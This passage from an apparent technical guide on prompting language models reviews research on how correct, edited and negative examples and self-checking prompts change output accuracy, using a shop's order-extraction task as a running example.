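Even a similar, correct example can do harm. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 example sentences about films, each correctly labelled "positive" or "negative". They then edited the sentences to reverse their meaning and corrected the labels. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", with the label "negative".

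Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4 percent with the original examples to 56.9 percent when all 32 examples were edited, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent. Larger models in the same families lost much less accuracy, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed.

Every example came with an instruction to judge the sentiment, so the models hadn't simply lost track of the task. Accuracy fell only a little when the researchers instead replaced examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east". Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples made reversing the meaning look like part of the rule, so the smaller models also reversed ordinary sentences.

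They define the usefulness of an example separately from its correctness:

$$\text{usefulness} = \text{error rate without the example} - \text{error rate with it}$$

Anyone can check whether an example is correct by reading it, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other examples and the messages the model will receive. Choosing examples by similarity may not keep harmful ones out. The edited sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals, so a search would often treat them as nearly the same.

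The shop could have the same problem if every example in its prompt were a customer correcting an order, such as "four chairs to Bergen, no, make it six", with 6 as the correct quantity. A small model might learn to use the last number in the message. Given "please send two lamps to Oslo by 3 May", it would then output a quantity of 3 instead of 2.

The order of the examples matters too, but not in the same way for every model. These are the accuracies when Qiu and colleagues edited 24 of the 32 examples:

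| Position of the edited examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 81.1% | 83.4% | 89.8% |
| In the middle | 74.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| At the end | 77.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Scattered at random | 88.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B did worst when the edited examples came first and best when they came last, although a developer might expect the examples nearest to the new message to matter most. The safest order for one model may work poorly for another.

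### Examples for newer models

Newer models often need examples less because they follow written instructions better. In their tests on circuit code, Collini and colleagues also ran every prompt with and without three fixed examples. The table shows how often a single attempt matched the reference circuit in a formal check:

| Model | Basic prompt | Basic, with examples | Structured prompt | Structured, with examples |
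|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 7.0% | 65.8% | 51.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before it answers, improved by almost the same amount with examples as with a structured prompt. Using both didn't improve it further, so they probably fixed the same problem. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons first, barely improved with examples.

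Adding examples to the basic prompt had opposite effects on the two small models. Qwen2.5-14B gained 11 points, while Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped producing correct circuits. The structured prompt lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score. Collini and colleagues suggest that longer prompts and the conventions of particular examples can lead a model to make mistakes, but their scores don't separate code that failed to run from circuits that did the wrong thing.

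Examples can still help reasoning models in some tasks, but the models may ignore them in others, as DeepSeek-R1-14B mostly did in the geometry study. Results also vary among recent models. Qiu and colleagues found that eight ordinary examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on hard logic puzzles from 82.0 to 87.1 percent but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 87.3 to 85.9 percent. The older Llama-3.1-70B gained far more, from 58.3 to 75.0 percent. With a recent model, it makes sense to start with a clear description and add examples only if they improve the results.

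### When examples are worth adding

What examples improve depends on why the output fails without them:

| What examples are likely to improve | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Validity | The model can do the task, but the description is unclear or the model doesn't follow it |
| Correctness | The format is already reliable, but the model needs to see how to interpret the input or choose between labels |
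| Both | The model lacks names or conventions that the output needs both to run and to be right |
| Neither | The description is already sufficient, or the task is beyond the model |

In any of these cases, examples that share an accidental pattern can make the output worse. A shop that wants to add examples should therefore test them on messages that don't follow the pattern, such as orders with the date before the quantity, and count valid records and correct records separately.

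## Wrong examples in the prompt

The shop could add a correct example with the date before the quantity. It could also show the model the mistake, labeled as wrong.

### Five ways to use a known mistake

Say the shop's log contains the message "by 20 June, four chairs to Bergen please", for which the model once recorded 20 chairs. The developer can turn this failure into a *negative example* by labelling the wrong record as bad:

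```text
Message: by 20 June, four chairs to Bergen please
Bad record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 20, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
```

This doesn't tell the model what the right record is. A *good and bad pair* adds the right record for the same message, and it can also include a reason:

```text
Message: by 20 June, four chairs to Bergen please
Good record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 4, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
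Bad record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 20, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
Reason: 20 is part of the date.
```

A *prohibition* states the rule in words and shows no output:

```text
Never take the quantity from the date.
```

An example with a *hidden error* presents the wrong record as if it were right:

```text
Message: by 20 June, four chairs to Bergen please
Record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 20, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
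```

The prompt doesn't mark this record as one to avoid, so it is a faulty example presented as correct, not a negative example. Min and colleagues likewise put random labels on film reviews without marking any as wrong. They found that models tolerate such labels, but this doesn't show that models can learn from errors that are marked.

Finally, the developer can use the failure only to *choose a correct example*. The log shows that the model has trouble with messages that start with the date, so the developer adds this one with its correct record:

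```text
Message: by 20 June, four chairs to Bergen please
Record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 4, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
```

The model never sees the record with 20 chairs.

### The argument for showing mistakes

A developer who wants to add negative examples could argue as follows:

1. Correct examples leave open where right outputs end and wrong ones begin.
2. A wrong example marks a point on the far side of that boundary.
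3. The model can read the label "bad" and avoid outputs like the one it marks.
4. By ruling out what is wrong, the model gets closer to what is right.
5. Negative examples therefore make the output more accurate.

The first premise is true for some tasks. If the prompt asks for a point within a square, no number of correct examples from the middle will show whether the edge counts, but a bad example on the edge will. But the chair message has only one correct record, so the good record with 4 chairs already rules out 20. Adding the bad record draws attention to the mistake but gives the model no new information.

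The third premise is less certain. Apart from the word "Bad", the negative example above looks just like a record to imitate, so the model may copy its pattern despite the label.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a single wrong output rules out very little. Even if the model reads the label perfectly, the gain depends on how likely it was to make that mistake. If it drops the mistake and keeps everything else in proportion, then:

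$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right}) = \frac{P(\text{right})}{1 - P(\text{mistake shown})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 60 percent chance of giving the right quantity and a 30 percent chance of taking it from the date. If a negative example rules out the date, the chance of a right answer rises to 0.60 / 0.70, or 86 percent. If it instead rules out a mistake that the model makes 1 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 0.60 / 0.99, or 60.6 percent. Negative examples should therefore help more when a few mistakes cause most of the failures than when the model can go wrong in many different ways.

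### Right, wrong and mixed examples for loop invariants

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) compares prompts with correct, wrong and mixed examples on program verification, a task that can go wrong in many ways.

A *loop* is a part of a program that repeats. A *loop invariant* is a statement about the program's variables that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. It lets a programmer prove something about the result without running the program. One of the study's sample loops starts with two equal numbers, x and y, and adds 1 to both for as long as x is below 1,024. The aim is to prove that x equals y at the end. An invariant has to meet three conditions:

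| Proposed invariant | True at the start | Stays true after each pass | Proves that x = y at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = y | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≥ y | yes | yes | no |
| x > y | no | yes | no |

The models wrote each invariant in a formal notation, and Z3, an automatic theorem prover, checked all three conditions. This tests whether the invariant is correct as well as valid. The researchers corrected some syntax errors by hand before this check, so the results don't show how often the original output would have parsed.

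Each negative example consisted of a loop, an invariant that fails for it, and a reason. For the loop above, the wrong invariant was x > y, and the reason was that the prover had found a counterexample. Each mixed example showed a right and a wrong invariant for the same loop. For each new loop, software picked examples with a similar structure.

The test set had 210 loops, all of which were known to have a findable invariant. A model solved a loop if at least one of its 50 answers passed the check:

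| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 21% |
| Correct only | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong only | 34% | 23% |
| Correct and wrong | 71% | 68% |

Correct examples worked far better than wrong ones for both models, by at least nine standard errors. The other differences are less clear. GPT-4o's fall from 40 to 34 percent is only 1.3 standard errors, and Mistral-large's score rose slightly, so wrong examples by themselves may have made no difference. Akhond and colleagues, however, take GPT-4o's fall as further evidence for correct examples.

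The result for mixed examples is also uncertain because GPT-4o's score is 71 percent in the study's table but 61 percent in its text. A fall from 76 to 71 percent is 1.2 standard errors and could be luck, while a fall to 61 percent is more than three standard errors. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 61 percent is also GPT-4o's score with correct examples and only ten answers per loop. With either figure, adding wrong examples to correct ones didn't help.

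Counting a loop as solved if at least one of 50 answers succeeds also doesn't show how reliable each answer is. If its answers were independent, a model with a 2 percent chance of success per answer would solve 64 percent of loops by this measure (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That may be acceptable to a developer who can check answers automatically, but not to one who uses the first answer.

### Why the wrong invariants didn't help

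The researchers explain this with the objection that a wrong example rules out too little. Any loop has endless wrong invariants, and knowing that x > y fails doesn't rule out x ≥ y, x = 2y or x < 1,000.

One of their examples suggests that copying also played a part. The right invariant for the new loop was that x lies between 1 and 101. With a correct example whose invariant was x ≥ 1, GPT-4o kept that condition and added the upper limit. These are the wrong example and the answer GPT-4o gave after seeing it:

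| | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Wrong example | x ≤ 11 and y = 10 − x |
| GPT-4o's answer | x ≤ 101 and y > 101 − x |

The answer has new numbers and a different comparison sign, but it keeps the wrong example's structure, including a condition on y that the correct invariant doesn't need. If GPT-4o copied from both examples, copying helped only when the example was correct. A single case can't show how often this happened. The prompt for correct examples told the model to follow the format of the example solutions. If the prompt for wrong examples kept that instruction, the instruction may have encouraged copying.

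Correct examples had another advantage, because some were almost the same as the new problem. In one pair printed in the paper, both loops start with the same values and do the same thing on each pass. The example requires a proof that x is 0 at the end, and the new problem requires a proof that x is not 1. Any invariant that proves the first also proves the second, so a model could solve the new problem by copying the example's answer. A wrong invariant for the same example would rule out only one answer. The gap between 76 and 34 percent may therefore be partly due to prompts that already contained a correct answer.

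Another of the study's prompts used the model's own attempts at the same loop. The models first wrote ten invariants for each of the three conditions separately. The researchers then listed all thirty in a new prompt, labelled each as correct or wrong, and asked the model to combine the correct ones. They included the wrong attempts to help the model avoid those mistakes. No model solved more than 8 percent of the loops this way, compared with up to 49 percent when the prompt gave written instructions and no worked examples. The researchers didn't test a list without the wrong attempts, so the poor result may come from the difficulty of combining attempts. But in a small trial on ten loops, they added a complete correct invariant to the list and none of the models' answers matched it, so labelling an invariant as correct doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

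### Earlier evidence from instructions for people

Doubts about negative examples go back at least to 2021. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called Natural Instructions from guidelines that researchers had written for paid online workers. It covers 61 language tasks, such as writing questions about a text. The guidelines contain correct examples, negative examples with reasons, and a separate list of things to avoid.

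They tested two models on new tasks, both with the full instructions and with the negative examples removed. BART, a small model, had first been trained on other tasks from the dataset, while GPT-3 had not. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Model | With negative examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 24 | 44 |
| BART | 32 | 35 |

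GPT-3 did much worse with the negative examples, even though they came with explanations. In three other tests, BART's score was the same or up to two points lower with them. People who read the same instructions said negative examples were useful for some tasks because they showed common mistakes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that learning from negative examples is surprisingly hard for models. Removing the examples also made the prompt shorter, which may partly explain why GPT-3 did better without them.

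Prohibitions did better. Adding the list of things to avoid to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's average score from 20 to 25. Most of the gain came from tasks that make a small change to a text, where the score rose from 34 to 58. On classification tasks, the score fell from 7 to 4. Bans on code fences in JSON have had similarly mixed results.

Yin, Li and Xiong (2022), in *ConTinTin*, disputed the conclusion about negative examples. They argued that the earlier result showed that the method had failed to learn from the examples, not that the examples were useless. They used the same dataset but trained BART on the wrong outputs instead of putting them in a prompt.

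Their first attempt trained the model to make wrong outputs less likely and right outputs more likely. This worked worse than training on right outputs alone. They suspect that the wrong outputs shared too many tokens with the right ones. For example, the bad chair record differs from the good one only in having 20 instead of 4, so a model that learns to avoid the whole bad record would also learn to avoid the right item, city and date.

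They then taught the model to produce the wrong outputs first and the right ones afterwards. This seemed to help, but the evidence is weak. In one comparison, learning ten more tasks beforehand improved a model's performance on a task by 5.06 points with the wrong outputs and 1.06 without them, but the standard deviations were 20.87 and 17.21.

Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't support using negative examples in prompts. Yin and colleagues had the model imitate the wrong outputs because they thought these still contained useful information about the right ones. One of the dataset's negative examples was wrong only because it broke a rule needed for automatic scoring. Imitating such an output could teach a model the general form of an answer, but not how to avoid a mistake.

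### Two studies in which wrong examples helped

Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, got better results by pairing good examples with bad ones. Most of their tasks were about style, such as writing a funny answer instead of a serious one. But in one task, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and a program checked that all five were there. This resembles a schema with five required fields. The bad examples in the prompts for this task were failed sentences the model itself had written.

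| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two correct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| One good and bad pair | 80.1% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| One pair, plus the model's analysis | 83.0% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

In the last row, the model first had to describe what made the good answer better than the bad one.

Comparing two correct examples with one pair is fair in terms of length, since both prompts contain two sample outputs. The pair did better with all three models. On 500 test cases, the gain was 2.4 standard errors for ChatGPT but only a little over one for each of the others. Adding the analysis made the gain over two correct examples statistically significant for all three. But Gao and Das didn't test an analysis of two correct examples, so the analysis may have helped even without the wrong sentence.

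The task also suits negative examples because a model that fails it has nearly always left out a word. One example is enough to show this mistake, and the correction is obvious.

In *Memo-SQL*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a model's past mistakes in turning questions into database queries. Each entry contained the question, a wrong query, the right query, the type of error and a suggested fix. They left out pure syntax errors, so the collection was meant to make queries more correct rather than more likely to parse.

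In one entry, the question asks for professors employed in the faculty. The wrong query searches for the position "Faculty", but the database uses the code "Faculty_eme". The suggested fix covers both this mismatch and the wrong columns that the query returns.

The model first wrote nine queries for each new question without seeing this collection. It then looked for errors in them, with or without examples, and a majority vote picked the final query. The score is the share of queries that returned the right result:

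| Examples shown during correction | Right result |
|---|---|
| No correction step | 66.4% |
| None | 66.6% |
| Four similar questions with correct queries | 67.4% |
| Four similar past mistakes with corrections | 67.5% |
| Four random past mistakes with corrections | 67.6% |
| Three to five similar past mistakes of different types | 68.5% |

Unselected mistakes did no better than correct examples. Choosing similar mistakes instead of random ones didn't help. The best result came from a filter that skipped a past mistake if an earlier one on the list already covered its types of error. Without the filter, most of the examples would have shown the most common types. For instance, nearly 40 percent of the model's wrong queries selected the wrong output columns.

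The lead over correct examples is 1.1 percentage points. If the test set had 1,534 questions, like its original version, that is about 17 queries. This is less than one standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Yang and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's output but not in the choice of questions. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that past mistakes make better examples than past successes.

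### Past failures that the model never sees

Some research on learning from mistakes doesn't put wrong outputs in the final prompt. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) used stored failures to choose correct examples for models that answer questions about pictures.

The model first answers the new question without examples. Software then looks for stored questions on which the model gave a similar answer and was wrong. For example, if the model answers that a building is made of brick, the software might find a picture of a concrete building that the model also called brick. The software uses the wrong answer only for this search. The prompt shows the picture with the answer "concrete", under a heading that describes it as a tricky example that the model had confused before.

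One model gave the expected answer to 43.16 percent of questions that need outside knowledge when its prompt contained ordinary correct examples. Adding randomly chosen past failures gave 42.86 percent, and adding matched failures gave 47.80 percent. The gain from matching is more than four standard errors with 5,046 questions. Matching raised accuracy in naming bird species only from 81.18 to 82.55 percent.

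Choosing similar examples helped here but not in the database study, perhaps because the two teams measured similarity differently. Yang and colleagues looked for similar questions and queries, while Zhao and Yu looked for similar mistakes, and similar questions don't always lead to the same mistake.

*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) compared showing a model a failure with using the failure as a search term. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of problems in arithmetic, common sense and joining letters. One prompt had two similar correct examples. Another replaced one of these with a similar wrong example and an instruction to avoid its mistake. The wrong example came from a different problem than the correct one and had no correction. With the wrong example, accuracy stayed the same on three sets and fell on four, by up to 4.2 percentage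 points.

A third prompt replaced the wrong example with the correct example most similar to it, and did better on all seven sets. Liang and colleagues therefore show that a wrong example can be worse than a correct one in the same place. This doesn't prove that failures are a good guide to choosing examples, because a prompt with two random correct examples scored within about two points of the third prompt on every set.

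### What the helpful examples had in common

The table compares the studies that put wrong outputs in the prompt. "Correction" means the prompt also contained a correct output for the same input.

| Study | Chosen for similarity | Reason | Correction | Compared with leaving out the wrong examples or using correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | no | yes | no | worse, especially for GPT-3 |
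| Liang and colleagues | yes | no | no | the same or worse |
| Akhond and colleagues, wrong only | yes | yes | no | far worse than correct examples |
| Akhond and colleagues, mixed | yes | yes | yes | slightly or clearly worse |
| Gao and Das | no | in the best version | yes | better |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | slightly better |

Both favourable studies paired the mistake with a correction, and three of the four unfavourable results came from prompts that didn't. This fits the problem with the argument's fourth premise, because a correction gives the model the right answer so it doesn't have to work one out. The geometry study also seems to have used pairs, and its small gain from them may have been due to chance.

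A correction isn't enough by itself, since the mixed examples for loop invariants had one too, along with a reason and a similar loop. One possible explanation is that their reasons weren't much use. A prover finding a counterexample shows that the invariant is wrong but not how to write a better one, whereas the database entries named the type of error and suggested a fix. The tasks and models differ so much that the table can only suggest what to test next.

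Similarity to the new question doesn't separate the good results from the bad ones. The formula above suggests choosing mistakes that the model is likely to make again. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) chose mistakes by how often they occurred. They ran a model several times on a set of practice problems and had a second model sort the failures into types. They dropped any type that occurred in only one problem and had the second model write advice about the most frequent of the rest, with a wrong and a correct example for each.

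With this advice in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems rose from 66.1 to 69.1 percent. The test doesn't show how much the wrong examples contributed, because the prompt also contained written advice and correct examples. The wrong examples were also unusual. One describes how a solver miscalculates distances in a geometry problem and gets 16 instead of 378, but it leaves out the faulty working, which gives the model less wrong text to copy.

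None of these studies measured whether negative examples make JSON more likely to parse or fit a schema. The closest test is Verma's prompt, which shows a fenced record labelled as incorrect beside a correct one, so the effects of the two records can't be separated. Code fences are still a promising case for a negative example, because the model keeps making the same mistake and there is only one way to correct it. A wrong quantity is harder to correct this way, because the bad record with 20 chairs helps only if the model infers that the problem was the date and not the number 20.

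## Asking the model to check its own output

A developer can write a negative example only for a mistake that someone has seen or can foresee, but can ask the model to check its output for errors without specifying them in advance.

### Four kinds of self-check

Researchers use the terms self-verification and self-correction for several procedures, which work in different ways:

| Kind | For the lamp order | What happens to the first record |
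|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify | The prompt adds "check your draft before you reply" | It stays a draft, if the model writes one at all |
| Review and rewrite | A second prompt shows the message and the record, and asks for a corrected record | The new record replaces it |
| Accept or reject | A second prompt asks whether the record matches the message, yes or no | The shop uses it, asks for another or passes it to a clerk |
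| Vote | The model answers the same prompt several times | The most common record wins |

A vote is a self-check only in a loose sense, because a program counts the outputs and the model doesn't review them. But all four kinds rely on the same message, schema and model, with no outside information. The geometry study used the first kind, and its results were slightly worse with the check than without.

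### How often a check has to be right

The case for self-checks usually goes like this:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
2. A model that has given a wrong answer can therefore often tell that it is wrong.
3. When the model revises its answers, it repairs more than it breaks.
4. Self-checks therefore make output more accurate.

The third step depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right before the check, *r* the share of wrong outputs that the check repairs, and *b* the share of right outputs that it breaks. Accuracy after the check is:

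$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-b) + (1-a)r$$

The first term counts right outputs that stay right, and the second counts wrong outputs that become right. Accuracy rises only if the repairs, (1 − a)r, outnumber the breakages, ab. Rearranged, the condition is:

$$\frac{r}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the geometry study, about 76 percent of the shapes had the right relation without a self-check. To break even at that level, a self-check has to be about three times as likely to repair a wrong shape as to break a right one (0.76 / 0.24 = 3.2). By the same formula, it has to be about a thousand times as likely to repair an invalid output as to break a valid one, because 99.9 percent of the study's outputs were valid.

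Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers broken (b) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
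| r / b | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| r / b needed for a gain | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with so many right answers that the new errors outnumbered the corrections.

The condition applies when a revised record replaces the first one. A check that only passes doubtful records to a clerk doesn't change any records, so the requirement is weaker. It raises accuracy among the accepted records whenever it rejects a larger share of the wrong records than of the right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 76 of 100 records are right, and the check rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. It accepts about 80 records, of which 85 percent are right, and the clerk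 handles the other 20.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RemoteZero* that checking an answer is substantially more reliable than generating one. They reason that a model generating an answer has to find it among all possible outputs, while a model checking one has only a single candidate to assess. They tested this on aerial photographs with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When the model had to draw a box around the region that suited a request, such as a place for an emergency evacuation by helicopter, it drew an acceptable box 43.88 percent of the time. When it was shown the correct region and asked whether it fitted the request, it scored 66.73 percent.

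The two scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never draws a correct box. The second score also seems to cover only correct regions, since the study gives the same figure elsewhere as the average probability of "yes" for those regions. If so, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 percent.

A checker's usefulness also depends on how often it accepts wrong answers. Yao and colleagues measured this in another test, apparently on a version of the model that they had trained further. The average probability of "yes" was 86.3 percent for correct boxes, 34.9 percent for boxes shifted out of place and 9.0 percent for regions without the target. That model could clearly tell right from wrong, but it was more likely to accept a near miss, such as a record with one wrong digit would be, than an obvious error.

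Checking an answer is much easier than generating one when the rules are explicit. In a *SAT* problem, the solver must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models solve such problems and then revise their answers. Revising removed 66 percent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong.

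One of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, did very differently on other tasks:

| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Multiple-choice expert questions | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

In the last row, the model changed most of its correct answers to wrong ones but still ended with more correct answers, because it had so few at the start. Many of its revisions there may have been just new guesses.

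The rules of a schema resemble the conditions in a SAT problem. A model can tell from the record alone whether the quantity is a whole number of at least 1, but it has to reread the customer's message to tell whether 2 is the right quantity, and that is the step it got wrong the first time. Self-checks should therefore be better at catching schema errors than wrong values. However, a validator can also catch schema errors, without the risk that a model will misread the rules.

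### Errors in the model's own text

The second premise is that a model can recognise its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer is 3, a model objected and answered 2, but when its own reply began with the same wrong answer, it stopped there without correcting it.

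Tsui calls this gap the *blind spot* and defines it as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often when the errors were their own than when they were the user's. A model with that drop that reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases with the user's errors would reach it in about 28 of 100 with its own.

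Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while typical examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without retraining.

The experiment provides only limited evidence that a self-check works when the prompt presents the record as someone else's. Most of the errors were planted, and models had much more trouble with mistakes they had really made, catching only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them even when the mistake appeared in the user's message. The experiment measures something close to *r*, but it doesn't measure *b* because every test case contained an error, so there was no way to see how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

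One of Zhang's models, OLMo-3-7B, corrected none of its mistakes when it checked its own work. It answered 1,319 arithmetic problems and then had to reply KEEP or CHANGE to each answer. The same 533 answers were right before and after the check. The model replied KEEP 869 times, so it endorsed at least 336 wrong answers. In another 432 cases, the software kept the answer by default.

Stronger models may find their remaining errors harder to repair, because they have already avoided the easy ones. Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 solved 66 percent of a set of arithmetic problems and repaired 26.8 percent of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94 percent and repaired 16.7 percent. DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and repaired about five, so the difference in repair rates could easily be luck. The difference in starting accuracy matters more,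 because by the condition above, GPT-3.5 could turn up to 13.8 percent of its right answers wrong and still gain accuracy, while DeepSeek could do so with only 1.1 percent.

### Repairs and breakages in practice

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The software in those studies stopped revision as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This sets *b* to zero, so any repair is a net gain.

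Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the key. The models answered, reviewed the answer and then answered again:

| Model and task | No review | Review, with answer key | Review, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

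GPT-3.5 may have done so badly on the everyday knowledge questions because they were multiple choice, the wrong options often sounded relevant, and a request to review the answer nudged it towards another option. GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic fell further, to 89.0 percent, after a second round of review.

Later results are more mixed. In Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

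*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares self-correction methods on seven sets of questions. In one method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its answer and then answers them. This raised average accuracy on arithmetic from 86.5 to 92.2 percent, though a plain instruction to reason step by step reached 92.0 percent. On code, which has to run as well as do the right thing, Chain-of-Verification raised the score from 72.7 to 77.0 percent. Another method, in which the model criticises its answer and then revises it, lowered the score to 67.5 percent.

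Tie and colleagues also measured how often Chain-of-Verification repaired and broke the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining these rates with the model's accuracy without a check gives the change we should expect:

| Questions | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | r / b | Needed | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 3.9 | 0.5 | +18.8 points |
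| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 4.5 | 4.3 | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 7.8 | 7.5 | +0.2 points |

The check worked best on HotpotQA, where it corrected half of the errors and made few correct answers wrong. The expected gain there is still almost zero because the model was already right so often. With only about 100 questions in each set, the two small gains could just as easily be small losses.

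Part of the large gain on GPQA may come from more usable answers rather than better reasoning. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, but the models averaged only 18.6 percent without a check. If Tie and colleagues kept the four options, many of the first answers were probably missing or unreadable, and the second attempt gave the models another chance to produce a usable one. Zhang's Llama-3.1-8B may have had the same problem, since only 17.4 percent of its first arithmetic answers were right, while Geng and colleagues got about 80 percent from that model.

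### A second chance to give a readable answer

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the gain from self-correction comes from making answers readable to the scoring software. The software counted a response as wrong if it found no final answer, which happened when a model ran out of tokens first or copied a placeholder from the prompt. The researchers split the total change in accuracy into the part from answers that were readable before and after self-correction but changed between right and wrong, and the part from answers that became readable or stopped being readable.

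These are the results for four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | Unreadable at first | Total change | Part from changed answers | Total change with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 14.3% | +2.0 points | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| 2B | 22.7% | +8.0 points | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 4B | 18.8% | +10.5 points | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| 9B | 19.8% | +14.5 points | +0.8 | +5.3 |

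Less than one point of the largest model's apparent 14.5-point gain from reviewing its work came from changes to readable answers. The two smallest models made their readable answers worse when they reviewed them.

For the last column, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had written before and after the review, and used constrained decoding to force a readable answer at the end of each version. Much of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain for the two larger models may be a real improvement, or forcing an answer may have led to slightly better ones.

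This effect may still be useful to a developer who can't enforce a format, but there are ways to get it with less computation. In one test, the researchers took arithmetic responses without a readable answer and had the 4B model continue them from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". The model gave the right answer in 63.5 percent of cases, compared with 19.2 percent for the full review.

Self-checking can also make results worse. When the review prompt encouraged the 4B model to work through every option again, its responses became longer and more of them ran out of tokens. The 10.5-point gain from readability became a 1.0-point loss.

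### The wording of the check

Even with the model and the questions fixed, the result depends on how the prompt asks for the check. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, had the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer questions about images and then judge its own answers with a yes or no. After a "no", it tried again. The researchers compared five direct checking prompts, and three others that had the model first write and answer one, two or three questions about its answer. These are the final accuracies for some of them:

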